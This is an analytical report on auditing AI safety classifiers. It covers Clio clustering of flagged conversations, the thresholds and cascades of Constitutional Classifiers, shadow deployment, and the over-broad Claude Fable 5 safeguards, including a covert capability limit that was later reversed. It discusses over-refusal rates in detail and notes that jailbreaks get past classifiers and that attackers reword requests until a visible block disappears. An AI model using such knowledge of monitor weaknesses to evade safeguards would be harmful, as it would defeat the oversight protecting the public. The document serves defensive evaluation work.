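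The under-flagged conversations included translations of sexually explicit text, which the classifiers often missed although Anthropic's policy covers them. The classifiers flagged 60% of a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many conversations in either cluster broke the policy. If only 31% of the roleplay conversations did, the classifiers could have flagged exactly those. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that a missed flag does not mean the user got the harmful content, since Claude may have refused or another safeguard may have blocked it.

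Anthropic is less clear about what it did with these findings. In the accompanying post, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company reports that it used Clio to identify wrongly flagged conversations, and that this helped its classifiers avoid flagging permitted ones. It gives no before-and-after error rates and does not specify whether it moved a threshold, retrained a classifier or rewrote a policy. The concrete actions it reports are against users, such as removing a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam. Clio had grouped these accounts together although no single conversation broke the rules.

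The comparison also depends on the concern score, which Tamkin and colleagues treat as ground truth for whether a flag was correct. On the 200 conversations that staff reviewed, Claude's scores and theirs had a rank correlation of 0.84. They ranked the conversations similarly, but the correlation doesn't show which score corresponds to a policy violation. The scale's example of a 4 is a conversation involving potential self-harm. A cluster of conversations with people in distress would have high concern scores and few flags, and the classifiers might be right not to flag it.

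Averages can also hide errors. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 conversations contains 50 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 50 others that are harmless. The harmful share and the flag rate are both 5%, even though the classifier has made 100 errors. Reviewers can use disagreements between concern and flags to choose which clusters to read, but they still have to label conversations to get an error rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guardrail for AI agents whose operators likewise use block rates, and disagreements between the active policy and one in shadow deployment, to pick cases to investigate rather than to estimate error.

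### Deciding what to repair first

After reviewers label a random sample of flagged and passed conversations in each cluster, the operator can rank the clusters. The three clusters in this table are invented. The error rate is the share of all conversations in the cluster that the classifier wrongly flagged or wrongly passed.

| Invented cluster | Conversations per week | Flag rate | Audited error rate | Errors per week |
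|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise a résumé | 40,000 | 2% | 2% | 800 false refusals |
| Ask about a relative's medication dose | 6,000 | 12% | 10% | 600 false refusals |
| Translate explicit fiction | 500 | 10% | 90% | 450 leaks |

Résumés have the most errors and translation the fewest, but the order is reversed for error rate. The number of errors is how many conversations a fix would correct, while the error rate measures how badly the classifier handles one kind of request.

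The number of errors in a cluster depends on how finely Clio divides the traffic. If Clio split the résumé cluster into four equal ones by profession, each would have 200 errors and all four would drop to the bottom of the list, even though the classifier hadn't changed. The error rate in each would still be 2%, but rates are unreliable in small clusters, where two or three errors can produce a high percentage. It seems sensible to look at both the number and the rate, and to add up the errors of neighboring clusters before comparing totals.

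Neither ranking accounts for how much an error matters. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, provides some evidence for false refusals by comparing near-identical prompts in two public chat logs that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models with precise enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user re-engaged by 3 to 17 percentage points. The rest showed no distinguishable effect. If the same drop applied to the 800 résumé refusals, there would be 24 to 136 fewer re-engagements a week. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate does not isolate mistaken refusals. How much a leak matters depends on the harm, so the operator has to judge how heavily to weight it.

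The right remedy depends on the scores and on whether reviewers agree. Say the threshold is 0.80.

- The résumé refusals all score between 0.80 and 0.84, and across all traffic only 20 harmful conversations a week score in that range. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would therefore remove 800 false refusals at the price of 20 leaks.
- The leaked translations score below 0.1, as do thousands of ordinary translation requests. No tolerable threshold would catch them, so the classifier needs new training examples of both explicit and harmless translations.
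- The rule behind the medication refusals prohibits "medical advice", and a second reviewer considers most of the 600 refusals correct. Somebody has to rewrite the policy to settle whether a relative may ask about a dose. Until then the 10% error rate mostly reflects the first reviewer's reading of the rule.

It also helps to check whether the classifier caused the error. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines a setup in which a classifier detects harmful prompts and an intervention then pushes the language model towards refusing them. With Gemma, most of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had misclassified as harmless, and adjusting the threshold would fix most of them. With Qwen, the classifier had usually detected the harmful prompt but the model had answered anyway, so adjusting the threshold would not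 fix most of those failures.

### Errors that follow wording

Clio groups conversations by a short summary of their topic, which omits most of the original wording. This is a problem when the wording caused the classifier's error. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit that sent large numbers of test requests to Claude models, Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests that contained forty digits written without spaces. It refused 44% when the same digits had spaces between them, and the system labelled refusals in these tests as cybersecurity matters. A two-sentence summary would probably be identical for both versions, so Clio would put them in the same cluster. If the two versions were equally common, the cluster would have a refusal rate of 22% and a name that didn't mention the spacing.

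Errors caused by one trigger word can also be spread over many clusters. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a safety monitor for AI agents, attributes most of the false positives it analyzed to security-sounding terms such as "disarm" and "webshell" that the monitor confused with violations. A word like "disarm" could come up in a game, a history essay or a peace negotiation, so each topic cluster would contain only a few of the false alarms. A single topic can also include several kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the prompts in 11 categories of refusal by subject and found politics and law in all 11, and technology and health in 10 each.

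Changing the facet helps with some of this. Tamkin and colleagues note that the question put to the model determines how conversations are grouped, and that it can be about the user's prompting style instead of the topic. An operator could add facets for format and language and compare flag rates across those. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) collects up to 5,000 harmless online comments that a model wrongly called toxic, generates the most likely speaker and situation for each, and looks for patterns in the results. This can reveal associations that a topic summary would miss, although a plausible scenario doesn't prove what caused the model's decision. For single words and symbols, the deletion procedure used by Markov and colleagues is a more direct test because it removes them from the text and measures the score again.

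### Rare harms and unstable clusters

A minimum cluster size hides any harm that only a few people ask about. Safety runs have no minimum, but k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a few rare ones usually end up in a larger cluster of different conversations. If 12 conversations with a concern score of 5 fall into a cluster with 488 that score 1, the mean is 1.10. Anthropic's published comparison leaves out clusters with a mean below 1.75 to keep the plot readable. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Those 12 conversations would still be identifiable by their individual scores, so it makes sense to review the highest-scoring conversations one by one as well as in clusters.

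Research runs do apply the minimums, which affects safety monitoring because Anthropic also passes misuse found in these runs to its Safeguards team. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the company merges clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially to protect privacy. This is probably right for published data, but it will make research runs worse at detecting misuse by small numbers of users.

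The same appendix warns outside researchers that cluster names tend to "assume the worst". One cause is the naming prompt, which states a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to look for one, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". An analyst who ranks clusters by name would therefore spend time on harmless ones. Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit "nothing notable" option, or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged. Errors can also arise because about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but Clio puts each conversation in one cluster. A flag caused by one topic can then count against a cluster about another.

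Clio's most serious limitation for an operator checking whether a repair worked is that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. For example, one run might find a cluster of 1,500 conversations about Dungeons & Dragons combat, 450 of them (30%) wrongly flagged. The next run might group the same conversations with 3,000 about board games, none of them flagged. The cluster's flag rate would fall to 10% even though the classifier had not improved.

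Anthropic advises measuring how common something is with a categorical classifier, which sorts every conversation into fixed categories, and using clusters to understand what each category contains. To repair a safety classifier, the operator can therefore turn a confirmed cluster into a written definition, such as "asks about combat statistics in a tabletop game". The operator can apply that definition to each month's traffic so that the months are comparable, and can add graded examples from the cluster to the regression set.

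### Other work on refusals and live moderation

Before clustering refusals from a log, an analyst has to find them and establish which component produced each one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts to each of several current models. Claude Opus 5 itself refused 790 of them, and the classifier in front of it stopped another 794. Of those 794 prompts, 517 had an external label of benign. Clustering the two groups together would mix errors that call for retraining the classifier with errors that call for retraining the language model.

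Searching for stock refusal phrases is also an unreliable way to find refusals. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave a refusal rate of 7.0%, while judges who read the answers gave 11.5%, because the model tends to decline conversationally. For GPT-5 mini, the search gave 32.8% and the judges 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

Ranking individual alarms is an alternative to grouping them when there are too many to read. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) trains a classifier on agent activity that people have verified as safe, then uses it to put the most likely false alarms at the top of the reviewers' queue. When reviewers had time for only 5% of the queue, this method found a third more false alarms than an existing method called PULDA. Ranking finds errors sooner, but someone still has to work out what they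 have in common.

The nearest counterpart to Clio's comparison on live data comes from the social network Bluesky, whose moderation labels are public. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) clusters the posts that the service labelled, including their images and videos, and has a model name the clusters. Three annotators checked the names of 31 clusters and found them largely faithful to the posts. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, can leave outlying posts unassigned, which avoids some of the forced grouping that k-means produces. But the clusters cover only posts that the service flagged, rightly or wrongly, and the paper does not estimate the service's errors.

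*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) looks for posts that Bluesky's labelling missed. It computes embeddings for 40 million posts and retrieves unlabelled ones that closely resemble posts the service had labelled. Annotators then judge the retrieved posts by Bluesky's official definitions. A chatbot operator could do the same with confirmed harmful conversations, and would find missed harms such as the explicit translations with far less reading than a random sample requires. However, the search needs examples that somebody has already caught, so it would have no starting point for a kind of harm that the classifier has always missed.

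## Setting a threshold on live traffic before it takes effect: Constitutional Classifiers

Shadow deployment shows what a new guardrail would block before it takes effect, whereas sampling and clustering find errors in one that is already blocking requests. Anthropic used shadow deployment in December 2025 for the second generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first generation, but the two figures measure different things.

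### A written list turned into training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of these classifiers. They start from a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the content to block and the content to allow. In the published example, which is for chemical weapons, the restricted content covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted content includes everyday chemistry, such as batteries and school laboratory work, and topics unrelated to chemistry. These include some harmful ones, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is only meant to catch chemical weapons.

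A language model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for every category, and a second model filtered out any refusals. The team created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also added harmless examples from contractors but, unlike OpenAI in 2022, used none from production traffic.

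They trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If that probability exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

With this design, an operator can correct a false refusal by adding a permitted category to the list. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding topics that one version of the classifier refused too often as permitted categories and retraining. Training with the permitted half of the list also improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40% compared with using only the contractors' harmless examples. This is probably because a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons needs a higher threshold to keep false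 refusals down, and then misses more attacks.

### What the first generation cost

An early prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with the same CBRN constitution refused about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure comes from a third system, which covered only chemical weapons.

To set its thresholds, the team tried combinations for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

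- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs;
- at most 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat;
- at most 5 percentage points of extra false positives on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal.

With these thresholds, the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The team then ran the system on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this rise was not statistically significant. If the classifiers judged the same answers that the baseline gave, they could only add refusals, and 19 in 5,000 would be consistent with a true rate of added refusals of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

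An average over all traffic doesn't show how the classifiers affect chemists. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier set.

The system needed 23.7% more computation to run the models. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges. The average input was 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607, so about 97% of the text the classifiers had to read was input.

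### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The first generation's output classifier received only the answer, which can look harmless without the prompt that produced it. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads each part of the answer together with the conversation before it. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

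The exchange classifier was more robust but needed 50% more compute than the researchers' reconstruction of the older design, in which a smaller model read the answers. To reduce compute, they built a cascade, the same arrangement as OpenAI's small classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner. In their first cascade, the screening model used about a third as much compute as the second model and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 for screening plus 0.10 for the second model, or 0.43. Screening accounts for 77% of that, so any further large reduction had to come from a screening model that needed less compute.

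A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses activations that the language model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. But the probe depends on the activations of one model, so changing that model can affect the probe.

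### From a token's score to a refusal

The production system makes its decision in five steps.

1. While Claude writes, the probe gives each token a score *z*, a weighted sum of the activations at that token plus a constant. This score is a logit: zero corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher values to a higher probability.
2. The system smooths the scores with a moving average, *m_t* = *α* × *z_t* + (1 − *α*) × *m_(t−1)*, where *α* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It only has to store the previous average.
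3. If the smoothed score exceeds the first threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two scores: *z_final* = 0.55 × *z_probe* + 0.45 × *z_classifier*.
5. If the combined score reaches the second threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise Claude continues its answer.

Smoothing prevents one odd token from triggering an escalation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues used a plain average over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +10, the average is about −3.1, which still clearly indicates harmless text. If all 16 score +2, the average is +2.

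The training method also had to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one of them later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, because it is labelled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token *t* by

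*w_t* = exp(*m_t*) / sum of exp(*m*) over all tokens in the exchange,

where *m* is the smoothed score. A token at +3 gets about 400 times the weight of a token at −3. The probe can then give the opening paragraph a low score at almost no penalty, even in the harmful conversation. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets a large weight, which suits a system where one flag is enough to stop the answer. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the success rate of recorded jailbreaks, and using both worked best.

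Combining the probe with the second classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On red-teaming exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers. Nearly equal weights gave the best results, although the team chose them on the same test set it used to report the gain.

### Why the probe can afford false alarms

In live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Each escalation required one run of the second classifier, which cleared about 99% of them, so those users would still have received their answers. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. Relying on the probe alone would also have been worse for scientists, because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

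The two thresholds therefore serve different purposes. The first has to be low enough that nearly all harmful exchanges reach the second classifier. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the combined score catches 95% of those, the system catches 93.1% overall. No change to the second threshold could raise the overall rate above 98%. In the earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming. They set the second so that the larger classifier on its own would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

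The probe's score still has a weight of 0.55 in the final decision, so the second classifier can outweigh a mildly high probe score but not always a very high one. Suppose the second threshold is zero (Anthropic does not publish the real one). If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −4, the combined score is −0.7 and the exchange passes. If the probe gives +4 and the classifier −3, the combined score is +0.85 and the system refuses.

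Google DeepMind uses a different kind of cascade, in which the probe can flag a prompt on its own. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe passes prompts that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those at or above the upper one, and a language model decides only the cases in between. This saves compute on obvious attacks as well as on obviously harmless prompts, but the language model can't correct a false alarm that scores at or above the upper threshold.

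Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe and sending about 8% of prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. For each method, they chose the thresholds that minimized a weighted sum of false positives and misses on validation data, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary harmless traffic. The validation data came from different sources than the test data, so that the thresholds would not be tuned to the test.

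### A month in shadow deployment

Anthropic ran its production system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many exchanges the run covered or whether anyone labelled the flagged ones.

The paper also does not explain how Anthropic chose the production system's two thresholds. For the earlier versions, Anthropic used the target of 0.1% on WildChat. The shadow run shows what the chosen thresholds did on live traffic, but the paper does not establish that Anthropic used the run to choose or adjust them.

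The production rates of all four systems they built show why a live measurement is needed.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

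The team had calibrated each of the first three systems to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, although for the cascade this applied only to the second classifier. In production, all three had refusal rates below 0.1%, and two were below 0.05%. The estimate from the public data was too high here, but with different users it could just as easily have been too low.

The main text and an appendix differ on when the team took these measurements. The main text gives 0.05% as the result of the month in shadow deployment, while the appendix attributes the production rates to "the first week after deployment". If the system was already refusing requests that week, people may have rephrased blocked requests and triggered it again, which cannot happen in a shadow run.

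A shadow run also cannot test whether blocking works. In the first generation's red-teaming program, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier's recorded decisions would have looked normal. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end.

Compute falls about 40-fold relative to the single exchange classifier and about 29-fold relative to the older design, which used less compute than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports roughly 1% added compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

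### Is 0.05% really an 87% improvement?

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the original system. The arithmetic is right, since 0.05 is 87% less than 0.38, but the comparison has several problems.

The 0.38% is a rise in refusals, so it excludes requests that the classifiers flagged but Claude would have refused anyway. If the classifiers had flagged 0.50% of conversations, and Claude would have refused 0.12 percentage points of that anyway, the rise would still have been 0.38%. The 0.05% is the share of traffic that the new system flags, including requests Claude would have refused anyway. The old system's flag rate was therefore at least 0.38%, and in this respect Anthropic's comparison understates the new system's improvement.

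The difference in scope also makes the improvement look smaller than it was. The 0.38% is for chemical weapons alone, whereas Cunningham and colleagues developed and tested the new system for all CBRN weapons. The first-generation figure closest in scope is 1.74%, and a fall from that to 0.05% would be a 97% reduction.

However, the reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that, but more than either of the two versions in between. Even this comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models and may have seen different traffic. The units may also differ, because Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, and a conversation with ten queries gives a classifier ten chances to refuse.

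Neither number is a false-positive rate, because nobody reports having labelled the flagged items. If all 500 flags per million exchanges were mistakes, the false-positive rate would be 0.05%, and if half of them were correct, it would be 0.025%. The shadow run therefore supports Anthropic's 0.05% "on harmless queries" only as an upper limit. Labelling a random sample of 400 flagged exchanges would give the share of flags that were harmless to within about five percentage points.

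A flag rate can also fall because a classifier misses more harm, and the shadow run cannot rule this out. Anthropic's evidence against this comes from red-teaming. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions). This is good evidence about determined attackers, but it does not measure the share of harmful exchanges that the system lets through in ordinary traffic.

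The published figures are strong evidence that the new system needs far less compute and refuses very few requests, but they don't establish how much false refusals fell.

### Log-only modes in commercial guardrails

Companies that sell guardrails offer customers the same kind of trial run. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that reports what the guardrail finds but takes no action. AWS recommends using this mode to study false positives and negatives, and deploying the guardrail only once it works as expected. LiteLLM's *Quick Start* documents a "logging_only" mode that scans each exchange in the background after it has finished, so the scan adds no delay. Future AGI's *Guardrail fires on the wrong requests* advises customers to switch a check from "Block" to "Warn" or "Log" before changing its threshold. It also cautions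 that a high count of blocked requests indicates which check to look at first but does not prove that the check is wrong.

Cloudflare's *Log mode vs production mode* describes a log mode that stores the full text of requests but uses three fixed rules, with no score-based logic to tune. In production mode, customers can write rules that use scores, but the system logs only metadata, so they can't read the requests afterwards. Neither mode logs the model's answers.

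Setting a threshold also requires scores for allowed requests, not only a log of would-be blocks. *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, a product guide, explains that a threshold just beyond the scores a guardrail receives produces no hits, as if the guardrail had never run. The product therefore records a score for every request it screens. Customers can use those scores to calculate how many requests any other threshold would have flagged, without running another trial.

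GOVERN's *Scoring modes*, the documentation of a small vendor, sets out the steps from logging to blocking. The customer starts in log mode, reviews at least 500 items, and sets the threshold 0.10 above the score that 95% of normal traffic falls below. For the next week, the system raises alerts without blocking. The customer then adjusts the threshold according to the false-positive rate and turns on blocking once that rate is acceptable.

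A review of 500 items is large enough to reveal a false-positive rate of several percent, but far too small to check a target like Anthropic's. Even if none of 500 harmless items is flagged, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.05%, reviewers would need about 6,000 harmless items with no false positives.

Recorded scores make a strict false-positive target easier to meet, because reviewers only need to label the highest-scoring exchanges. Suppose an operator has scores for a million exchanges, nearly all of them harmless, and wants a false-positive rate of 0.05%, or about 500 false refusals. Reviewers label exchanges from the highest score down until they reach the 501st harmless one, and the operator sets the threshold just above its score. If a fifth of the top-scoring exchanges are harmful, reviewers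 need to label about 626.

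## Narrowing an over-wide filter after launch: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that it knew were too broad, then narrowed them after release. The model came out on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Because the model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners. Everyone else got Fable 5, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

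When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the design. Requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between, such as a request to find security flaws in a program. The classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of harmless requests that are close to the ambiguous ones. Anthropic's earlier models had a margin too, but Fable 5's was much larger, and in biology it covered almost every question.

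The margin catches some harmful requests that look harmless. It also weakens jailbreaks, because many of them get a model to do only slightly more than the classifiers allow. If the blocked requests just past that limit are harmless, such a jailbreak gains the attacker very little.

A simple cost calculation shows why an operator might block requests that are almost certainly harmless. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *r* the cost of blocking a harmless request, and *L* the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *r* on average and answering costs *p* × *L*, so blocking is cheaper when

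*p* > *r* / (*r* + *L*).

If one leak is as bad as 10,000 false refusals, the cut-off is about a 0.01% chance of harm, so the operator should block even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless. A fallback justifies a wider margin, because a user who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses less than one who gets no answer. If a fallback is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the cut-off drops to 0.002%.

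Anthropic publishes no such numbers, but its reasoning is similar. Its post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies the launch settings on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It says the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while the classifiers improved.

The launch figure of under 5% is a poor measure of how often harmless requests fell back. It includes correct blocks, and it counts sessions, so a session with ten fallbacks counts the same as a session with one. Suppose every session has 20 requests and exactly 5% of sessions contain a fallback. If fallbacks are spread randomly across requests, about 0.26% of requests fall back. If ten of the 20 requests fall back in each affected session, as might happen to a biologist, the share is 2.5%. The average also doesn't show which users are affected, as was the case for chemists under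 the first Constitutional Classifiers.

### June: a question about protein and a hidden safeguard

Users found false refusals within a day. The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on June 10 but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

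These anecdotes exist only because the fallback was visible. A user who sees a notice knows that a classifier fired and can report it, which partly corrects the usual shortage of complaints about false refusals. Anthropic asked for such reports through a feedback command in its coding tool Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its chat products and an appeal form for developers. The reports help to find errors but can't measure how common errors are, because people who complain are not a random sample of those affected.

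One of Fable 5's safeguards deliberately weakened the model's help with requests related to building frontier language models, without notifying users. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. The methods, which the blogger thezvi quotes from the card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included altering the prompt, "steering vectors" (numbers added to the model's internal activations to change its behavior) and light retraining. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

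AI researchers and policy experts objected strongly, mostly to the secrecy. Anthropic apologized and reversed the decision within 48 hours. Requests of this kind would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

The hidden version was also hard to tune. A programmer whose harmless request it wrongly flagged would get a poor answer and could reasonably blame the model. Users therefore couldn't report false positives, and Anthropic would have had to find them all through its own audits. At 0.03% of traffic, a million exchanges would contain 300 weakened answers that looked like the model's ordinary mistakes.

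Anthropic warned, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. This makes sense because an attacker who can see each decision can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, and the classifier has to flag a wider range of wordings to prevent that. Anthropic did not publish how many more false positives resulted.

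### July: blocking one bypass

The next change made the filter broader. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompting method that got past Fable 5's cyber classifiers, and after learning of it, the US government placed both models under export controls on June 12. Anthropic suspended access for all users and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is the true-positive rate for one technique that the company already knew about and had trained the classifier against. It does not measure how well the classifier catches modified versions of that technique or cyber misuse in general.

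Anthropic also admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say by how much. The size of the increase matters because routine coding is so common. Suppose a service gets a million harmless coding requests and 20 attempts at the bypass each day, and the new classifier raises the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points. The service then blocks 1,000 more harmless requests a day to stop about 20 attempts, or 50 for each attempt.

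Anthropic says those attempts were not very dangerous. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could also identify the software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had identified, so it classed the bypass as a minor one that reached only the safety margin. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to get the model back on sale. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but this is Anthropic's account of their view.

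If the company was right, it accepted more false refusals to defend a region of mostly harmless requests. That can still be reasonable, because a gap in the margin may lead to one that lets harmful requests through, and the company also had to satisfy the government. But this means the width of the margin did not depend on error rates alone.

Anthropic drew a similar lesson about the lack of an agreed way to judge jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

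- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can already do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

An operator can use the scale to estimate *L*, the harm from a leak, separately for each kind of leak. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things. The operator could then tolerate some low-scoring leaks to avoid the false refusals that blocking them would cause.

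### August: a new biology policy

On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Like the Constitutional Classifiers, this one learns from a constitution. The update had five steps:

1. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution and described the harmless uses in detail.
2. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments.
3. They developed new training data from the rewritten text.
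4. They retrained the classifier.
5. They verified that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests.

Anthropic reports that in its testing the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 should now answer users' questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so the company does not yet consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

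Biology requests that fall back now go to Claude Opus 5 rather than Opus 4.8. The newer model is more capable, so users probably lose less from each remaining false refusal. A count of fallbacks doesn't measure this improvement.

Anthropic illustrates the update with a diagram in which the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moves towards the harmful end. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of fallbacks in an afternoon, but it might not have separated harmless requests from harmful ones. If the launch classifier's training data marked nearly all biology as content to block, a pupil's question about cells and a request for help with a toxin had the same label. Training on such labels would not teach the classifier to score the two differently, so its score would mostly measure how much a text resembles biology.

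The invented scores below show what follows. The system blocks a request that scores 0.50 or more.

| Invented request | Launch classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a blood test result | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Summarize a school chapter on cells | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Dual-use toxicology, in plain terms | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Dual-use toxicology, in vague terms | 0.90 | 0.81 |

To let the blood test through without retraining, the operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.93. That would also let through the vaguely worded toxicology request, while the school chapter would still be blocked. The retrained classifier separates harmless requests from dual-use ones, so the threshold can stay where it is. Anthropic says its real classifier has also become better at making this distinction.

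The written policy had to change before the classifier could be retrained. Under a policy that blocks almost all biology, a fallback for "What is protein?" is a false refusal because the request is harmless, but it may not deviate from the policy. Reviewers who compared decisions with the written policy could therefore have marked thousands of these fallbacks as correct, and training on more of those labels would only have taught the classifier to block biology more reliably.

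### What the 85% counts

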